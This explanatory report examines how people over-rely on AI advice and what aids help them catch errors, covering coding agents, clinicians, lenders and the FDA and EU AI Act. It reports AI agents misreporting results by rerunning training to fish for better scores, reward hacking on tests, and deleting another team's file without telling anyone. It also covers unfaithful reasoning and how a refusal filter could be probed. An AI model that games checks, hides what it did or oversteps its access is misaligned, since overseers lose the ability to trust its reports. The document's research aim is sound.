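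Both models wrote reports that suggested success, but when they had struggled to make progress, they had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's working notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report omitted them. Both reports also presented the methods as new and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the statements weren't directly untrue, but people had to check every result to find out what was missing.

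Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective. Suppose a method has no effect, a model's true score is 60, and chance typically moves each run's score by about one point in either direction (a standard deviation of 1). The best of ten runs will average about 61.5. A summary that gives only that score will seem to show an improvement of a point and a half, and the engineer can't correct for this without knowing that there were ten runs.

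The task was research, where failure is common and a good score is hard to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents given six days likewise completed all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Agents have fewer reasons to exaggerate in routine programming, but 41% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said their agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

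### How often agents cheat

An agent can also make the test result misleading. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* warns that coding agents may modify their own tests. An agent might also write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

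So an engineer who switches models, or whose tool switches automatically, may need to check much more. However, the rates are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan designed, so they don't measure how often an engineer's own tasks will go wrong. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, but a test of whether the space was free would have passed.

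Agents seem to behave differently depending on what they know about the checks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A pass is therefore better evidence when the engineer keeps some tests where the agent cannot read or change them, although those tests can also miss cases.

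Some requirements have no automatic test. *Why do models task game* includes an exercise in which an agent must make a chart display in under 150 milliseconds without spoiling its appearance. The project's automatic checks cover neither requirement, so an agent that has met only one can still mark the work as ready for review, and the reviewer will see that every check has passed.

There is little data on cheating by AI agents in everyday work. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, and a language model classified 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the number of tasks that went well is unknown.

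### Whether diffs and other aids help engineers find faults

A diff is a useful check on an agent's summary because ordinary software computes it from the files, so a correctly generated diff includes any changed line the agent left out. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. This doesn't show that diffs make developers more careful, because those who are already cautious may be more likely to inspect them. Diffs also leave out actions that change no code. A log would record those, but only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

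These surveys and trials did not test whether explanations or confidence marks help engineers find faults, though developers want them. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources, and one respondent told Wu and colleagues that an agent should "clearly explain what it changed" before asking for approval. But clinicians' preferences poorly predicted which explanations helped them, and the same could be true of engineers.

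Accuracy ratings from other language models improved the reasoning of physicians who received flawed advice, so a second model's ratings of risky lines of code might also help programmers. But breast-screening readers looked less at cancers their AI tool had failed to mark, and programmers might likewise skim lines that a tool had left unhighlighted. A trial would need to plant faults both inside and outside the highlighted lines and count the faults programmers found in each group.

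### Designs that nobody can fully test

A structural engineer can't load a finished bridge until it collapses, and a process engineer can't let a chemical reactor overheat to see whether the emergency system works. They rely instead on calculation and simulation, which check a design against assumptions that may be wrong.

Suppose an AI tool chooses a steel beam for a roof. The beam spans 6 metres and the tool assumes a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre. For a beam supported at both ends, the greatest bending moment (the turning effect the beam has to resist) is:

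load × span² / 8 = 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres

If the tool has overlooked ventilation equipment that adds 3 kilonewtons per metre, the correct figure is 58.5, which is 30% higher. A simulation that takes the tool's load as its input will confirm the design, however accurate its physics. To catch the mistake, the engineer needs a list of the loads the tool assumed. In software, a user's unexpected request might expose a missing case soon after release, but the missing load on the roof might go unnoticed until a heavy snowfall.

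Rare failures are hard to test for even when the equipment is available. If a shutdown valve is allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, an engineer would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row to be 95% confident that it meets that limit. A handful of successful trials of an AI-designed safety system would therefore provide very little evidence that it rarely fails, and the engineer would have to rely much more on the reasoning behind the design.

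None of the surveys and experiments above studied structural or process engineers, so we can only infer whether they follow wrong AI advice as clinicians do or catch it by routine calculation. The nearest evidence is from the 65 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving requests without close review more often than other developers did.

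## What makes an explanation useful

A developer who approves an agent's request without reading it may be acting reasonably, because most requests are harmless and reading them takes time. A radiologist who skips a marked spot and a lawyer who leaves a citation unopened face the same choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain by checking, often without realizing it. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

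### The cost of checking

A simple formula captures the account's main prediction. A person checks an output when:

believed chance of error × loss if the error goes unnoticed > cost of checking

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a generated configuration file is wrong, and a wrong file would take 60 minutes to fix. Skipping the check would lose an average of 0.05 × 60, or 3 minutes, so the engineer will skip a check that takes five minutes. An explanation that points to the few lines that matter could shorten the check to two minutes, and the engineer would then do it.

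An explanation can also change what the engineer believes. If a fluent paragraph lowers the engineer's estimate of the chance of error to 2%, the expected repair time falls to 1.2 minutes, and the engineer skips even the two-minute check. If the true chance is still 5%, skipping the check is a mistake, because over 100 such files the engineer saves 200 minutes of checking but loses 300 minutes to repairs.

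*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes sources, which make an answer easier to check, from explanations, which may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

The formula assumes that a check always finds the error. If the engineer's check finds only half the errors, it is worth half as much, or 1.5 minutes in the first example. The formula also counts only losses that matter to the person deciding. If a hospital judges doctors by how many patients they see, doctors lose more by spending a minute on checking, although a missed diagnosis harms the patient just as much.

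### Testing the account with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, usually the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, where tracing a route unaided took the most effort. It made no detectable difference in easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in medium ones, where they had expected a benefit. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and worked no better than the suggestion alone. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

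In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people readily reject advice when the mistake is obvious.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A person can verify a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Few professional tasks allow such a direct check. For example, a heat map over the correct part of a lung doesn't prove that the patient has pneumonia. If this is right, better explanations alone can't solve the problem in much of medicine and lending.

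The account fits much of what professionals do. The lung specialists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed investigated unexpected marks, while the more hurried breast specialists mostly dismissed them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate.

People may lack the ability to interpret an explanation, even one that is easy to read. Clinicians shown heat maps of a biased model could see at a glance that it was highlighting bones, but many didn't recognise this as a sign of bias. People may also check badly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet over-reliance remained. Some asked the chatbot to verify its own answer.

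Researchers also seldom measure how likely a person thinks an error is. Without that measurement, they can use the account to explain any skipped check afterwards by assuming the person thought the answer was safe. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the reward and the difficulty of the maze, but not this belief. They also found no sign that written directions increased over-reliance by making the AI seem more trustworthy, but a list of turns is much less persuasive than a fluent argument.

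### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about persuasion in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong unaided. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI, which was right half the time. The table shows how often participants agreed with it.

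| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a useful aid should do. On these averages, showing both gives the highest accuracy as long as the AI is wrong less than about 43% of the time. Above that rate, sources alone do better. A developer might therefore keep the explanation and add sources, even though the explanation weakens the protection that sources give against wrong answers.

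Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 27.6%, and their confidence in their own answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Smyth (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, likewise found that longer explanations raised confidence even when the extra length didn't improve the answers' accuracy.

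Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. Everyone received the same payment whether their answers were right or wrong, so the cost-benefit account predicts little checking. But 45 people clicked a link on every question that had sources, which fits the account only if curiosity or conscientiousness counts as a benefit.

Participants who opened a source took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. When the AI was wrong, they were right more often than those who had sources but didn't open them (37.0% compared with 24.2%), but they still got most of these questions wrong. More careful people may have been more likely to open one, which could explain some of the difference.

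Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Loan evaluators also made better overrides when a model's reasons seemed to conflict. A developer who removes contradictions from explanations without correcting the answers could therefore deprive users of a helpful warning.

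Asking the tool for more explanation may be a poor substitute for checking its answers. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up requests such as "explain step by step". They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can be easy to check and still misdescribe how the tool reached its answer. This hardly matters to a lawyer checking one point of law, who can read the cited judgment to see whether it supports the point, even if the software added the citation afterwards. It matters more to someone who needs to know when the tool will fail again. If a faithful explanation shows that a pneumonia score depends on the patient's age, that is a reason to distrust the model's other scores as well.

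Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether that reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a line of hidden data that gives away an answer. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. For example, if a hint changes a model's answer to 40 questions and the model mentions it in 10 of them, its reasoning is faithful 25% of the time on this test.

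In another kind of test, researchers cut the model's reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on the part they changed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of this kind on Claude models, in which the connection between reasoning and answers varied substantially by task. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning will be faithful on diagnoses because it was faithful on mathematics problems.

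The reasoning and the final answer can also differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in open-weight models. In the Epoch AI experiment, Fable 5 described the repeated training runs openly in its working notes but played them down in its report.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites an essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that argues a model's written reasoning may be highly informative even if it fails tests of faithfulness. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a long calculation to get it right. A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that it would also hide the steps of a difficult task.

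Users often can't see a model's full reasoning. Anthropic lets developers display a summary of its models' thinking but refuses requests to reproduce the reasoning word for word. If the summary leaves out a hint, an outside tester can't tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it. A bank's auditor faces the same uncertainty when checking whether a model took an applicant's ethnicity into account. The auditor would learn more by changing that detail in otherwise identical applications and comparing the results.

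For everyday decisions, a user may do better to ask for evidence than to ask how the model reached its answer. A doctor can check a quoted blood result against the patient's record, whether or not that result influenced the model.

### Deciding first and forced pauses

Developers can also change when people see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people recruited online to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. A simulated AI identified this ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

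| Design | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same, so forcing must have reduced the benefit of correct advice. Working backwards from the averages, people were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing when the AI was correct.

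Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI's advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the advice was right. At those rates, it would raise average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough, but it shows why forcing makes most sense where following wrong advice does far more harm than ignoring right advice.

Forcing also takes time and makes a tool less pleasant to use. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 cases. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose the design its staff preferred might choose the less safe one.

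Results with clinicians are less clear. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 before or after assessing written cases themselves. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while those who decided first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant.

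On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so being open to its advice usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether deciding first protects physicians from wrong advice. The skin-disease experiment suggested that it might, but only in small groups.

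In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the AI tool along with the case. The researchers had instructed the tool to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the physician's view influenced it. A doctor could then mistake their own opinion, repeated by the tool, for a second opinion. The software could prevent this by recording the doctor's judgement without showing it to the model.

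Recording a judgement can also make a person less willing to change it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding an AI's answer until an accountant has entered an estimate, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first estimate.

Forcing designs don't always work. In a study cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may most need a prompt to think.

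Another approach is to have a person and an AI assess each case independently, then have a person who has not been influenced by the AI approve the final choice. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), this worked better than giving people AI advice, even with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. The comparison with explained advice drew on more than 50,000 human decisions. The researchers attribute the result to people being poor at telling good advice from bad and relying on AI too little overall. A person still has to work through every case without help, so an organisation would save little labour.

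### Statements of uncertainty

A tool can also signal when people should be careful. *I'm Not Sure, But* reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers.

The way an AI tool words its confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 4% when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A strong hedge therefore has much the same effect as a refusal, because people rarely use the answer.

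Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and hedges 20, including six of the wrong ones. If people rely on 4% of hedged answers and 68% of the rest, they follow about three wrong answers and 52 right ones. If the tool never hedged and people relied on 68% of all its answers, they would follow about seven wrong answers and 61 right ones. Hedging prevents about four mistakes but makes people look elsewhere for about nine right answers they could have used. If the tool hedged at random, people would still pass over right answers, but they would be no more likely to avoid wrong answers than right ones.

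Hedging helps only if it reflects a real chance of error. Smyth found that matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The accuracy ratings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* may have similarly helped physicians by showing them which cases to check more closely. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with the system's intended users.

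### What a useful reason for a refusal would contain

Researchers haven't tested which reasons help professionals after a refusal. Judging from the cost-benefit account and the experiments on withheld predictions, a useful reason would reduce the effort needed to finish the task safely and make clear that part of the task remains undone.

| What the reason states | What the user can do | Error it might prevent |
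|---|---|---|
| Whether the cause is policy or lack of knowledge | Go elsewhere, or supply more information | Rewording a request that can't succeed |
| Which part is missing | Check that part by hand | Treating a partial answer as complete |
| That the tool made no finding | Keep the question open | Taking silence for an all-clear |
| Where to turn | Ask a named colleague or use an approved tool | Dropping the task |

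For the network engineer with the break-in log, the message might read: "A cybersecurity policy blocked part of this request. I have not analysed lines 40 to 52, and they may be harmful. Your incident-response team can examine them." The engineer could use the rest of the analysis and would know which lines to pass to the team.

Wording alone may not be enough, because clinicians in the abstention study by Jabbour and colleagues undertreated even though they had been told what a missing score meant. Along with giving a reason for withholding a diagnosis, a tool could require clinicians to enter their own estimate for it before moving on. This would take time and might cause unnecessary treatment.

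The reason given for a refusal should also come from the part of the system that stopped the request. A language model that writes its own reason may produce a false one, whereas a classifier can often report the category it detected. Anthropic's interface can recommend another model, but only in limited circumstances, such as when an automatic fallback was too busy to answer.

Detailed reasons could help people misuse the tool, a concern that was also behind the dispute over Anthropic's hidden safeguard. How much they would help depends on the detail. If one line of a 64-line log triggers a filter that always responds the same way, someone who resubmits half of the remaining lines each time can find that line in six attempts. Naming the line would save a determined attacker only those six attempts, and it would help an honest engineer who might otherwise give up.

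The real advantage to an attacker could be larger, because a filter may react to several lines together and a company may notice repeated attempts. Anthropic charges for some refusals partly to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Revealing a score for how close a request came to passing would be more dangerous than revealing the location of the problem, because the attacker could see whether each change had helped.

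A reasonable compromise would be to tell every user the broad reason for a refusal, what information is missing and where to get help, but to keep scores and thresholds secret. The tool could also show verified professionals which passage caused the block. In biology, where a single successful misuse might be catastrophic, even that could reveal too much. Tools have much less reason for secrecy when they merely lack information. For example, attackers gain nothing useful from learning that a legal assistant can't find a judgment.

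### The FDA's independent-review criterion

Some laws rest on the assumption that people can catch a tool's mistakes if they can see the basis for its advice. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain clinical software from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so most of the diagnostic tools in the experiments would not qualify. Software that doesn't qualify is still allowed, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

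The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

General information about a tool makes some errors easy to catch. A doctor who reads that the developer validated a tool only in adults can quickly decide not to use it for a child. But general information doesn't show which individual recommendations are wrong. To identify those, the doctor needs the facts about the patient that bear on each recommendation and enough time to check them against the record.

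The guidance does take time into account. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software for time-critical decisions may fail the independent-review criterion, though the FDA doesn't explain which decisions count as time-critical. National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. The evidence supports this caution, since people check less when checking takes more effort. But doctors can be short of time even when a decision isn't an emergency, as the breast specialists showed.

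The FDA has also become more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists adopted far more wrong diagnoses when shown five possibilities than when shown one. That one experiment gives the FDA's change some support, although it involved only a few wrong diagnoses.

The exemption's weakness is that it depends on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation, even if they never do. A mistake may then reach a patient without the clinician or the regulator having examined the tool closely. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA still relies on the same statutory framework, so revised guidance can't remove this weakness entirely.

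### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar assumption about high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and the tools used to score people's creditworthiness. A law firm's research tool or a programmer's coding assistant is usually not high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

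These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but there is only weak evidence that awareness protects people. Physicians trained to question language models still did worse when the advice contained errors, and developers who knew of problems with coding agents approved more of the agents' actions without close review. Being able to override a system helps only if the person using it notices that it is wrong. Lenders' overrides worked best when the lenders had information the model lacked, so an organisation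 could improve oversight by giving reviewers a fuller file and time to read it.

US and European regulators could measure whether oversight works by asking a developer to plant errors in realistic cases and have clinicians or loan officers review them at their normal pace. The developer would report how many errors the reviewers catch with and without the explanations. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 independent errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. A regulator could then decide whether missing about one error in five is acceptable for that use.
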